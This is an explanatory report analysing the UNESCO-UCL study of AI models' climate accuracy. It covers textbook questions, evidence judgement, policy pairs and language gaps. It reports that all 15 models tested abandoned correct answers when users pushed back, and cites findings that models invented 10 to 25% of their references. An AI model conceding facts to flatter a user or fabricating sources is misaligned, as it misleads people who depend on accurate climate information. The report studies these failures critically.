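# The UNESCO-UCL study of how AI models handle climate facts, policy questions and user disagreement

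## What UNESCO and UCL published, and how the study is put together

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?* is a study of how well AI language models answer questions about climate change. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and University College London (UCL) presented it on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The models answered about 90% of climate questions correctly in English, according to Symons (2026) in *Can you trust AI on climate?*. When users disputed correct answers, all 15 models in that test gave way, and Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. In a separate test with no user disagreement, the models answered questions about how pairs of climate policies work together. They averaged 33.8%, no better than random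 guessing, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), Global Issues' reprint of the UN News report on the launch.

### Authors and title

Leona Verdadero is the lead author at UNESCO. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, names Professor Ivana Drobnjak as a lead author at UCL. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) lists Maria Perez-Ortiz, of UCL's computer science department, as senior author, which in research papers usually means the person who supervised the work. Press reports that name only one of the two lead authors therefore do not contradict each other.

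UCL seems to have done most of the scientific work. Heath writes that UCL researchers led the study and UNESCO published it. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, identifies UNESCO's partner more specifically as the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL, a university post that works with the agency under a formal agreement. UNESCO's interest is in what it and other UN bodies call information integrity, meaning an information environment in which people can find accurate and reliable information. Together with the UN and Brazil, Global Issues notes, the agency chairs the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, and it published the study as part of its work for that programme.

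UN News calls the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, while Das calls it "Can we trust AI on climate information?" and links to UNESCO's announcement. The launch date, partners and number of models match, so both titles refer to the same report. Poosuwan (2026), a Thai-language article about the study on the news site ThaiPublica, quotes a subtitle in English: "Why it seeks to please the user, and fails on complex reasoning and multilingualism". The subtitle is harsher than some of the data. "Fails" is fair for a score at the level of guessing, but the lowest accuracy that UN News gives for any language is 78.3%, in Swahili, which is a real gap but too high to call a failure.

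### The basic terms

A large language model (from here on, a model) is an AI system trained on text to produce text, and a chatbot is a product built on one. A model learns patterns from an enormous body of writing, so what it can state correctly about the climate depends heavily on what that writing contained. The language of a question can matter for the same reason. According to TechCentral.ie's summary of the report's explanation, a multilingual model does not necessarily work out an answer in one language and then translate it, so its performance in each language depends on the amount and quality of the training text in that language.

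A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, so researchers can compare many models on the same test. Several benchmarks cover climate. *EcoEval*, by Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, presents one that covers misinformation, false beliefs and attitudes to climate policy. The UNESCO-UCL researchers used nine climate and environmental datasets, two of which they made for the study. The other seven presumably existed already. Older datasets allow comparison with earlier work, but if their questions and answers were public, they may have ended up in the models' training data, and a high score would then partly reflect memorisation of the test.

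Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points, not per cent. For example, the models averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, a gap of 10.3 percentage points, which makes the Swahili figure about 11.6% lower than the English one. The two measures differ more when the drop is larger, so the distinction matters most for the results on user disagreement.

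A question about a pair of policies has three possible answers: together they achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, less than that sum, or the same. Random guessing would be expected to get a third of these questions right, so the chance level is 33.3%. The models scored 33.8%, half a percentage point above chance.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Pushback is a user's disagreement with an answer the model has just given, and a concession is a change from a correct answer to the user's incorrect one after pushback. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged answers that the models had got right, because a model should change its answer when a user points out a mistake.

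### The tests and their samples

The study was a group of tests with different tasks and different numbers of models, though the press treated it as one examination. The table combines the details from UN News, TechCentral.ie, Das, Heath and InternetUA.

| Test | What the models had to do | Sample | What the published figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate knowledge | Answer textbook-style questions | Up to 33 models, on the nine datasets | The best models |
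| Open-ended explanations | Explain climate topics in their own words, for climate scientists to judge | Not stated in the accounts available | A comparison with PhD-level work |
| Evidence-judgement task | Say whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim | Up to 33 models, on the nine datasets | The best models |
| Single policies | Identify the effect of one measure, such as a coal tax, on global temperature by 2100 | Up to 33 models; part of a set of 656 policy questions | The best results |
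| Policy-interaction questions | Say whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects | Up to 33 models; part of the same 656 questions | An average over models |
| Languages | Answer the same questions in different languages | Five of the 33 models, in 13 languages | An average for each language |
| Pushback | Keep to a correct answer while a user disputes it | 15 models | A fall in accuracy, in percentage points |

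The researchers took the correct answers to the policy questions from En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator by the non-profit Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management. They used a simulator because textbooks don't list the combined effects of policies such as a coal tax and a reforestation programme. The 656 questions seem likely to make up one of the two new datasets, but TechCentral.ie does not say whether they do.

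"Up to 33" means that 33 was the largest number of models in any test. UN News wrote that researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages. The headline of a Turkish notice from the day before the launch, Haberler's *Antalya'daki COP31'de UNESCO 33 yapay zekanın iklim bilgisini 13 dilde inceledi* (2026), omits "up to" and says that UNESCO examined the climate knowledge of 33 AIs in 13 languages. That would make 429 combinations of model and language. Heath and InternetUA both report that only five models took the test in all 13 languages, which makes 65. Five models are a small sample for generalising about AI in Swahili, especially if they resemble one another.

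### Why the results do not add up to one score

A single score for the models' overall reliability would mean very little, because it would depend on how the tests are counted. Averaging the middle of the range for climate knowledge (92%), the middle of the range for judging evidence (74%) and the 33.8% for policy pairs gives 66.6%. Counting the policy questions as two tests, by adding the best result for single policies (94.5%), raises the average to 73.6% without any change in the models' behaviour.

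The scales also differ. Random guessing scores 33.3% on policy pairs. UN News describes the evidence-judgement task as a choice between "supported" and "contradicted". If those were the only options, guessing would score 50%, and a result of 74% would be about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With a third option, such as "not enough information", it would be about three fifths of the way. Neither UN News nor InternetUA gives the number of options, so it is unclear exactly how good the result is.

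The pushback result measures a change in accuracy, whereas the other tests measure a level. Subtracting its 35 points from the headline 90% to get 55% assumes that the 15 models in the pushback test started at 90% on the questions used there. The available accounts don't give their starting accuracy. TechCentral.ie reports the 90% for the research as a whole and says only that those 15 models generally answered neutral questions accurately. The 33.8% figure came from different questions, asked without pushback, but a reader can easily mistake it for the result of pushback when it follows "90%" and "gives way when users disagree" in consecutive sentences.

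The design allows comparisons within each test, either between languages for the same five models or between the same 15 models' answers before and after a user disagrees. These comparisons are the strongest evidence in the study because the models and questions stay fixed and only one thing varies. Most of the doubts about how the researchers chose the samples do not weaken them.

### The best models and the average model

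The last column of the table matters because correct figures from the same test can support opposite newspaper headlines. Suppose one of 33 models scores 95% and the other 32 score 70%. The best result is 95%, but the average is 70.8%.

The published results mix best scores with averages. UN News reports that the best models scored 88 to 96% on textbook-style questions, and Heath adds that the figure depends on the test. The 71 to 77% on the evidence-judgement task is also for the strongest systems, so a typical model presumably did worse. The 33.8% on policy pairs, however, is an average over models. InternetUA compares it with the best result for single policies, 94.5%, which is more than 60 points higher. Part of that gap may come from comparing a best score with an average. Measuring how much harder the pairs were would require the best score on both tasks or the average on both.

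An average at the chance level is also ambiguous. All the models may have been effectively guessing, or some may have scored well above a third while others scored below it because they kept making the same mistake, such as always answering that two policies simply add up. The second case would be better for anyone free to choose a good model.

Even the headline figure of "about 90%" has this problem, because it could be a rounding of either the best models' range or the 88.6% that five models averaged in English. Which one it refers to affects what readers can infer about the models outside the top group.

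The best result is useful to a ministry that plans to buy the strongest model available, though the top score among 33 is partly due to luck. Someone worried about what the public reads needs an average, but a plain average over models gives a little-used system the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

### Which models?

Accounts of the study describe the models as "leading", but neither UN News nor InternetUA names any of them, says when the researchers ran the tests, or mentions whether the models could search the web.

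This is a serious gap, because each of them can change the result. In a trial by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, some chatbots gave wrong answers about false claims circulating online and then gave correct ones days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so the date of the question and access to recent pages evidently mattered. Search probably matters less for textbook-style climate questions, because the main cause of global warming does not change from week to week. It could matter a lot when a user pushes back, because a model with search can look for the paper the user claims to have read. The policy questions would be much easier for a model that could run a simulator than for one that had to reason from memory.

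It is also unclear whether the UCL team tested the chatbots that people use or the models behind them. Researchers often send questions to a model directly through a programming interface, which bypasses the standing instructions and extra tools that a company adds to its chatbot. If the UCL team did this, the results apply to the chatbots only indirectly.

Readers cannot tell from the study whether any particular model on sale in December 2026 was among the 33 tested, and they cannot use it to rank companies. They also cannot tell whether a weak average reflects the newest systems or older and smaller ones in the sample. Testing must have taken place some unknown time before publication, so developers may have replaced several of the models by the time delegates in Antalya heard the results. Newer models may well do better on policy pairs, which test reasoning. It is harder to guess whether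 they also concede less, since a model can produce the right answer and still drop it when a user disagrees.

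## Tests of climate knowledge and of judging evidence

On textbook-style climate questions, the best models in the UNESCO-UCL study got 88 to 96% right. The strongest models did much worse, at 71 to 77%, when they had to say whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. TechCentral.ie gives their average on that task as 75%. Poosuwan relays the report's explanation that an impressive memory for established facts masks poor reasoning about new scientific evidence. That is plausible, but the gap of about 17 points could have other causes, since the two tests are different.

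### Textbook questions

The scores of 88 to 96% depended on the test, so part of the spread may come from differences between the datasets. The same model could score 96% on an easy set and 88% on a hard one. Neither Heath nor UN News says whether the models chose from a list of options or wrote their own answers, which can affect scores a great deal.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems, each in two forms. In one, the model picked from four options. In the other, it had no options and had to write a program that computed the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Even after the researchers corrected for lucky guesses and accepted any number within 20% of the right one, six models scored 20 to 39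 points higher with options. The responses showed that options helped because a model would compute a wrong number and then choose the nearest option.

Those were calculations, so the size of the effect does not apply to questions about facts. But answer options help with facts too, because a model can rule out the implausible ones. If the UCL team used multiple choice, the figures of 88 to 96% probably overstate how often the same models would answer correctly without options.

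Memorisation is harder to assess. Ran and colleagues tested for it in their own set of 436 textbook problems by changing the numbers in 346 of them and recomputing the answers, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. They also reworded every problem. Accuracy barely changed, although they caution that this does not rule out an advantage from familiarity. A climate fact has no numbers to change in this way, and a knowledge test is supposed to reward knowing it by heart. Memorisation is a problem only if a model has learned the wording of a test question and would miss the same fact in different words. Comparing the scores on the study's two new datasets with those on the other seven would be a reasonable check, but none of the press accounts gives that breakdown.

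An accuracy score also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes overstate or understate climate change. Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, took statements about climate impacts from a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Models frequently overestimated the impacts compared with the IPCC's experts, and did so more when Tamang asked them to answer as a climate scientist. The coverage of the UNESCO-UCL study focuses on the opposite error, models that deny the role of carbon dioxide.

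### Explanations at "PhD level"

According to Heath, the models can also produce open-ended explanations that climate scientists judge comparable to PhD-level work. The public accounts do not say who the judges were, how many explanations they read or whose work they used for comparison.

Such answers are harder to grade because an explanation has no single correct option. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early scheme, based on research into science communication, that divided quality into eight dimensions. *NLP for Social Good* (2025), a survey of the field, lists them as style, clarity, correctness and tone, which concern presentation, and accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty, which concern content. Grading these separately keeps a fluent answer that leaves out the uncertainty from passing as a good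 one.

In *CLINB*, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) built on that scheme and found that four leading models matched or exceeded people at PhD level on knowledge and presentation, a conclusion very close to the one Heath reports. The UNESCO-UCL report may be drawing on this work or on a similar exercise, though no public account links the two. Either way, *CLINB* shows what a comparison with "PhD-level work" can involve.

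The CLINB team, which included Google DeepMind staff and climate scientists, took real questions from the logs of a climate chatbot. For the human side of the comparison, the team used "hybrid" answers that an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted and a person revised, usually a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher. The newer models were therefore compared with edited drafts from a weaker model, rather than with what a climate scientist would write alone.

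Graders compared the answers in pairs, and the team turned their preferences into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The expert graders gave Claude Opus 4.1 a rating of 1115, the hybrid answers 1015 and GPT-5 906, so they preferred the hybrid answers to GPT-5's about two times in three. Six senior academics then regraded 72 comparisons on which the experts and an automatic grader had disagreed. They put GPT-5 ahead of the hybrids, but with very wide margins of error. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts had grown used to the style of Gemini's answers. The result is clearer for knowledge alone, where the experts rated all four models above the hybrids.

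The models' references were much worse than their prose. Without web search, between 10 and 25% of the references were invented, depending on the model. An explanation can therefore read like doctoral work but cite papers that do not exist, so a reader may be unable to check it against its sources.

### How an evidence-judgement task works

The public dataset *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) is an example of this kind of task. It pairs each of 1,535 claims about climate change, collected from the internet, with five sentences from Wikipedia. Human annotators labelled each of the 7,675 pairs as "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". The accounts of the UNESCO-UCL study do not name its datasets, so it is unclear whether Climate-FEVER was among them.

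One claim is that Greenland's melting ice sheet is already a major contributor to rising seas, and that losing all of it would raise the oceans by six metres and flood many of the world's largest cities. One of the Wikipedia sentences paired with it puts the rise from a complete melt at 7.2 metres.

A recall question on the same subject would be how far the sea would rise if all of Greenland's ice melted. The answer is about seven metres, and a model only needs the figure to have appeared often enough in its training text to get it right.

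Judging the pair first requires splitting the claim into the present contribution, the six metres and the flooded cities. The sentence from Wikipedia addresses only the six metres and gives a different figure, so the next step is to decide whether the difference matters. Someone who takes "six metres" literally would say that the evidence refutes the claim, while someone who takes the point to be that the seas would rise by several metres would say that it supports it. A third reader might choose "not enough information" because the sentence leaves out the present contribution and the cities.

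The dataset's label is "supports", based on one annotator's vote. Either of the other answers would be hard to call a failure of reasoning, because knowledge of glaciers doesn't settle how much rounding to allow.

Background knowledge can even lead a model to the wrong label. The task is to judge what the given evidence shows about a claim, and a true claim can be paired with a sentence that doesn't support it. A model that relies on background knowledge will tend to label such a pair "supports" because the claim is true.

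### How reliable are the answer keys?

The people who labelled Climate-FEVER often disagreed. Diggelmann and colleagues measured the labellers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha averaged 0.334 and ranged from 0.091 to 0.522 across ten batches of claims.

The method of settling disagreements between annotators also affected the labels. Each pair got the label that most of its annotators chose, or "not enough information" if they tied. In six of the ten batches, each pair had only two annotators, so every disagreement was a tie. As a result, between 25 and 60% of the pairs in those batches got the label "not enough information", whatever the evidence contained. A model that sided with one of the two annotators would be marked wrong.

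Some of the labels are also hard to defend. One claim holds that humans caused more than 100 per cent of the past century's warming. The annotators marked four sentences as supporting it, all of which attribute "most" of the warming to humans or call them its main cause. They marked a fifth, which also attributes "most" of it to human emissions, as "not enough information". The claim makes sense, because human activity can cause more warming than occurred if natural influences were cooling the planet slightly, but Diggelmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the claim being incoherent. Evidence for "most" does not establish "more than 100 per cent", so a careful reasoner would lose marks on the four "supporting" sentences.

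Errors like these limit the score that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose a test has two options and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the answer key. A model that scores 75% would then have a true accuracy of about 81% if the key were wrong for a tenth of the pairs, and about 92% if it were wrong for a fifth. Since 92% is the middle of the range for textbook questions, an error rate of one in five in the key could account for the whole gap.

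Other researchers have found similarly flawed answer keys. When Ran and colleagues audited the set of 670 problems, they flagged 19 of its 67 question templates as defective, and removing those raised the models' computed scores by 6 to 18 points. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), two researchers reread 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on political claims, all of which the key had marked as errors. They agreed with each other on 60, and found that GPT-4 had not been wrong in 38 of those.

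*ClimateBert* (2021) cites a specialised method that scored 0.72 on Climate-FEVER after researchers removed the "not enough information" pairs. That figure is an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is not the same as accuracy. Still, if a small system from 2021 and the best models of 2026 both score in the seventies on this kind of task, one obvious explanation is that the labels limit how high scores can go.

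The labels are less likely to be to blame if the UCL team offered only two options, as UN News's description suggests. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) relabelled part of Climate-FEVER. The new labels matched the old ones much better for "supports" and "refutes" than for the other categories, so a test without those other categories would have a more reliable answer key. Annotators agreed more closely in *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), where they sorted climate claims by disinformation narrative and each pair reached an agreement of 0.75 to 0.82 on a similar scale. That is a different task, but it suggests that careful instructions can produce much better labels than Climate-FEVER's.

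### Is the weakness in reasoning?

Memorising test questions would raise a model's score on evidence, so it cannot explain a low one. It could at most widen the gap between the textbook and evidence scores, if the textbook questions had leaked into training data more than the evidence pairs had. The information that press accounts describe as "new" may also have been new only to the conversation, since a pair from a dataset published years ago would not be new to a model that had trained on it.

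Models can also get a pair right without using the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave some systems only the claims and asked for the labels. A simple method based on word frequencies beat random guessing by 15.0 F1 points (with every label weighted equally) on Climate-FEVER and by 26.7 on ClimateCheck, a dataset that pairs climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts. A claim's wording evidently reveals a good deal about its label. If the UCL datasets have the same flaw, some of the 71 to 77% came from recognising familiar falsehoods, and the models are worse at weighing evidence than the score suggests.

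The other climate benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare with the study because they set different tasks. *Climate-Eval* (2025) combines 13 datasets, including Climate-FEVER, but it tests open models of up to 70 billion parameters, well below the leading systems. The table gives the best accuracy from the benchmarks whose scores can at least be set side by side.

| Test | Task | Best accuracy | Random guessing |
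|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO-UCL, textbook questions | Answer a climate question | 88–96% | Not stated |
| UNESCO-UCL, evidence | Judge a piece of evidence against a claim | 71–77% | 50% if there were two options |
| Climate-FEVER, in Usmanova and colleagues | Label a claim, with four options | 45.2% | 24.2% |
| ClimateCheck, in Usmanova and colleagues | Label a claim, with three options | 61.8% | 34.9% |
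| Atmospheric science, in Ran and colleagues | Choose from four options | 94.5% | 25% |
| The same problems, in Ran and colleagues | Compute the answer | 60.0% | Near zero |
| AtmosCoder-Bench, by Ran and colleagues | Compute the answer, with a checked key | 97.6% | Near zero |

The low scores on Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck do not show that the UCL team's models, which scored 71 to 77%, were exceptionally good. Usmanova and colleagues mostly tested older and smaller models, and the systems that used evidence had to find it themselves. Giving two Llama models the right evidence raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 points across four datasets. The winning system on ClimateCheck received no evidence. The UCL team supplied the evidence, so failed searches cannot explain its models' errors. Usmanova and colleagues also treat differences of less than about five points as noise from the labels.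 By that standard, only UCL systems near opposite ends of the range differ by more than noise.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97.6% on problems that often need several steps of calculation. Such calculation is reasoning by any ordinary definition, so this score is the figure hardest to reconcile with the view that models reason poorly. Ran and colleagues found that when leading models still failed, they often applied a standard method to a problem whose conditions ruled it out. Judging evidence takes a similar skill, since the model has to detect when a familiar fact does not quite bear on the claim. Difficulty in judging whether a method or fact applies therefore explains both sets of results better than poor reasoning does.

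Even that may be too harsh if a model just requires more or less evidence than the annotators did. *Listen to the Context* (2025) describes an automatic claim checker and tests it on 3,348 Climate-FEVER pairs on which every annotator had agreed. The checker was right 67.1% of the time. It got 99.7% of the unsupported pairs right but only 20.6% of the supported ones, because it accepted a claim only when the evidence stated it explicitly. Its problem was this very strict standard of proof, which developers can adjust far more easily than they can fix an inability to reason.

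The gap between the models' scores on recalling facts and on judging evidence is probably real, since nothing in the accounts suggests that a fifth of the study's answer key was wrong, but its size is uncertain. Publishing separate scores for supported and contradicted claims would show whether the models were too strict or too lenient. Testing climate scientists on the same pairs would be even more useful. If they also agreed with the key only about 80% of the time, the best models would be close to expert level on this task. A score of 95% would fully justify the study's warning.

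## The same questions in thirteen languages

The five models given the language test scored 10.3 points lower in Swahili than in English, the largest gap in any public account of the UNESCO-UCL study. EcoPortal's *La UNESCO revela que 8 de cada 10 modelos de IA ceden* (2026), a Spanish-language article, adds that scores in Spanish, French and Portuguese were within one percentage point of those in English. The table combines EcoPortal's figures with those from Global Issues and InternetUA.

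| Language | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 | Errors relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11.4 | 1 |
| Spanish, French, Portuguese | Above 88% | 10 to 12 | About 1 |
| Hindi, Bengali | 83.6% | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 18.6 | 1.6 |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| Five other languages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The models made nearly twice as many mistakes in Swahili as in English. Verdadero told UN News that the same question in another language can get "totally different responses", which is true of some questions but not most. Even if the models never missed the same question in both languages, they would have answered 66.9% of the questions correctly in both.

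The averages could hide large differences between the five models. If four of them lost 3 points in Swahili and the fifth lost 39.5, the average loss would still be 10.3. A spread like that is realistic. *HealMed* (2026), by the HealMed Research Team, gave 14 models medical questions in nine languages, with translations that medical experts had corrected. The average loss in Swahili was 15.4 points, but six models lost fewer than 10.

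No public account mentions pushback in any language other than English, so it is unknown whether users can talk a model out of a correct answer more easily in Swahili than in English.

### Where a gap can come from

The most obvious cause is a shortage of text. A fact that appears thousands of times in a model's English training data may appear only a few times in Swahili. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict how much text is available, since Bengali has far more native speakers than French but much less text online. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that models generally fell further below their English performance in languages with fewer digital resources, though the paper does not treat the differences as causal.

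Models also process text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Software designed around English text tends to keep common English words whole and split words in other languages. The Swahili word "hatutapunguza", for example, means "we will not reduce", and a badly placed split could obscure the "ha-" that makes it negative. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, split words can produce too weak a signal to activate the parts of the network that would compute the answer.

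Translation errors in the test may explain some of the gap. The accounts of the UNESCO-UCL study don't mention who translated the questions or whether native speakers checked them. *HealMed* compared scores on machine translations with scores on corrected versions, and in Swahili the two differed by an average of 3.8 points. That is more than a third of the climate study's gap, although bad translations did not always lower the scores. Correcting the Swahili raised accuracy by 3.3 points on a dataset where models had to judge whether one clinical statement followed from another, which is similar to the evidence-judgement task.

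A model can also learn a fact in one language and fail to retrieve it in another. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, looked for this with more than 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries, each in its original language and in English translation. If a model gets only one version right, it probably has the knowledge but cannot reach it from the other language. (Each question had four options, so some of these cases are lucky guesses.)

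The leading models in that test usually did better in the original language than in English. On questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those about physics, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. Most open models, which anyone can download, did better in English. Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B scored 37.5% in the original languages and 53.8% in English.

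Translation may explain part of the leading models' result, because English was the translated version. In the UNESCO-UCL study, the questions were presumably written in English. If so, both studies found higher scores in the questions' original language, and some of the Swahili gap would come from translation. Translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because most of the models in *HealMed* lost at least 10 points in Swahili even with corrected translations.

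### Do models work in one language and translate?

Poosuwan relays the report's unqualified statement that multilingual models do not reason first and then translate the answer. TechCentral.ie's more careful wording, that they "do not necessarily" do so, fits the evidence better.

A model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can trace what happens in each. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes an old disagreement over whether models convert every language into English internally or use structures that languages share. The newer work it covers supports shared structures, finding that the middle layers represent meaning in a form not specific to any language, even when English does not dominate the training text. *What, Where, and How* (2026) summarises other studies consistent with this finding, including one that found language-specific neurons mostly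 in the first and last layers.

So the report is right that a model need not go through English. But the Swahili score suggests that a model's climate knowledge in one language doesn't come only from text in that language. There is little Swahili text about climate science, and a model that relied on it alone would be unlikely to answer 78.3% of the questions correctly. The model probably learned most of the science from text in other languages and sometimes failed to connect the Swahili question to it.

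Models can also translate in a more literal sense, since many now write out their reasoning before they answer and can do so in a different language from the question. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy was 92.9% in English, 84.3% in Urdu and 54.3% in Swahili. A second measure, which seems to count only correct answers worked out in the language of the question, was 92.9% in English but zero in Urdu and Swahili. If that reading is correct, the model reasoned in one language to answer in another, and still scored 38.6 points lower in Swahili than in English, probably because it had trouble understanding the questions.

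### Is the gap narrowing?

The UNESCO-UCL study's average gap of 10.3 points between English and Swahili looks large if all five of its models were among the strongest. The closest comparison is *HealMed*, which also combined knowledge questions with judgements about pairs of statements. Its five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. One open model scored 26.8 points lower. These figures are averages over groups of languages, so they are not directly comparable with a gap between English and Swahili. The UCL team may have found a larger gap because it included a weaker model or used rougher translations.

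Other recent tests also show the best models losing little in languages other than English. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5% on scientific reasoning in English and 86.1% in the region's languages that have little digital text. Its score fell more on questions about a passage of text, from 87.9 to 81.7. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on the foundations of early literacy in Swahili. The best model got 97.8% of the 135 questions right, and the model in 62nd place got 80%. The best models are evidently good at Swahili, but a mid-ranked one may not be.

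*M-GATE* (2026) found that, across successive models, average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little digital text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for well-supported languages. The gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because the well-supported languages had little room to improve.

Progress is uneven even among leading developers. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 for quality with African and South American languages, while the next-best model scored 43.7. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score but also the largest drop in other languages.

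Short-answer tests can also understate the gap between languages that users experience. When ten models wrote free-form answers to the medical questions in *HealMed*, half of the Swahili responses had problems with terminology. The share of responses that scored below 3 out of 5 was 10.3% in English and 47.2% in Swahili, although GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash still did well in Swahili. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that open-ended answers were consistently worse in Hindi and Swahili than in English. Most people ask chatbots open-ended questions, so the 10.3-point gap from short-answer tests could be too low for a typical model, even if it is too high for the best ones.

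### Climate risk and local data

Verdadero argues that the gap matters because speakers of the weaker languages live mainly in South Asia and East Africa. EcoPortal notes that the IPCC counts both regions among the most vulnerable to climate change. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports more narrowly that speakers of some of the weaker languages live in regions that climate change affects disproportionately.

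The geography is right, but the languages used in high-risk countries are not always ones that models handle worse. Mozambique, which cyclones hit repeatedly, has Portuguese as its official language, and Niger, in the drought-prone Sahel, long used French. Models scored about as well in both languages as in English. That is of little help to the many people there who mainly speak Makhuwa or Hausa, which may not have been among the 13. Heath describes all the tested languages as widely spoken, so the study probably missed the largest gaps. In *HealMed*, the average loss in Zulu was 28.9 points, almost double the loss in Swahili.

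Many people in Kenya, India and Pakistan can ask in English, so the gap mostly affects those who cannot. They may also have fewer sources to check an answer against, so each mistake could do more harm.

A more serious limitation is that the study asked the same questions in every language. A model could close the entire Swahili gap on these textbook questions and still give poor local advice. A farmer in Tanzania is more likely to need to know when to plant a particular crop after late rains than why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and that kind of knowledge often exists mainly in local sources. Romanou and colleagues found that the leading models scored 14.5 points lower on such knowledge than on widely documented facts about a region, even in the original language. AI World's *More legible, less believed* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Atkins and colleagues that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4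 about natural hazards in 191 countries. The answers broadly matched established risk indices for floods and cyclones but were weaker on droughts, and GPT-4's accuracy was still uneven across regions.

The report calls for technology companies to invest more in local datasets and multilingual development. More text in Swahili, for example, should help models understand Swahili questions. *Artificially Fluent* (2025) found that training a model on Swahili gave better accuracy than training it on English and translating, although it used a small model of an older type. More climate text in English would be a poor substitute. The medically specialised models in *HealMed* still lost 13.6 to 20.8 points in the languages with less digital text.

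Users of weaker models can instead translate their questions into English. Across all the questions in *INCLUDE-2.0*, English versions raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 34.7% to 47.0% but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 79.7% to 71.2%, so translating is bad advice for users of leading models. Translation also cannot supply facts that a model never learned. Romanou and colleagues found regional questions, concentrated in particular countries, that models missed in both the original language and English. These questions are the strongest case for local datasets. Companies would need to collect local knowledge for them, because translating existing climate material into more languages would not add the missing facts.

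## Climate policy questions checked against a simulator

The models averaged 33.8% on questions about pairs of policies without any pushback, so sycophancy does not explain this result. The summary of IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) makes the two sound connected by reporting that 15 models abandoned correct answers after pushback "while policy analysis accuracy fell to 33.8%". "Fell" suggests an earlier, higher score on these questions, but none of the accounts mentions one.

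### What En-ROADS computes

En-ROADS is a simulator of the world's energy, economy, land use and climate that runs in a web browser. Users move sliders to set variables such as a coal tax, a carbon price or the rate of economic growth, and the program recalculates its projections to 2100. According to Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS User Guide*, more than 100 graphs update as the sliders move, including one of global temperature. Climate Interactive designed the simulator for policy workshops and role-playing games.

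The simulator tracks stocks, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, and the flows that raise or lower them. Its equations have no general exact solution, so the program moves forward in small time steps. Climate Interactive explains that at each step, the program multiplies the net flow into a stock by the length of the step and adds the result to the stock. According to Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Simulator Science*, the simulator has about 21,000 equations and each step covers about 45 days. A run from 1990 to 2100 therefore takes nearly 900 steps, which the program completes in 60 milliseconds.

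The accounts of the UNESCO-UCL study don't describe how the researchers turned this output into an answer key for their 656 questions, but the method can largely be inferred from the questions. A question about one policy requires two runs, one with the policy and one without, and a question about a pair of policies requires four. The table shows these runs for an invented example.

| Run (all figures invented) | Warming by 2100 | Warming avoided |
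|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3.0°C | – |
| Policy A alone | 2.8°C | 0.2°C |
| Policy B alone | 2.5°C | 0.5°C |
| Both policies | 2.4°C | 0.6°C |

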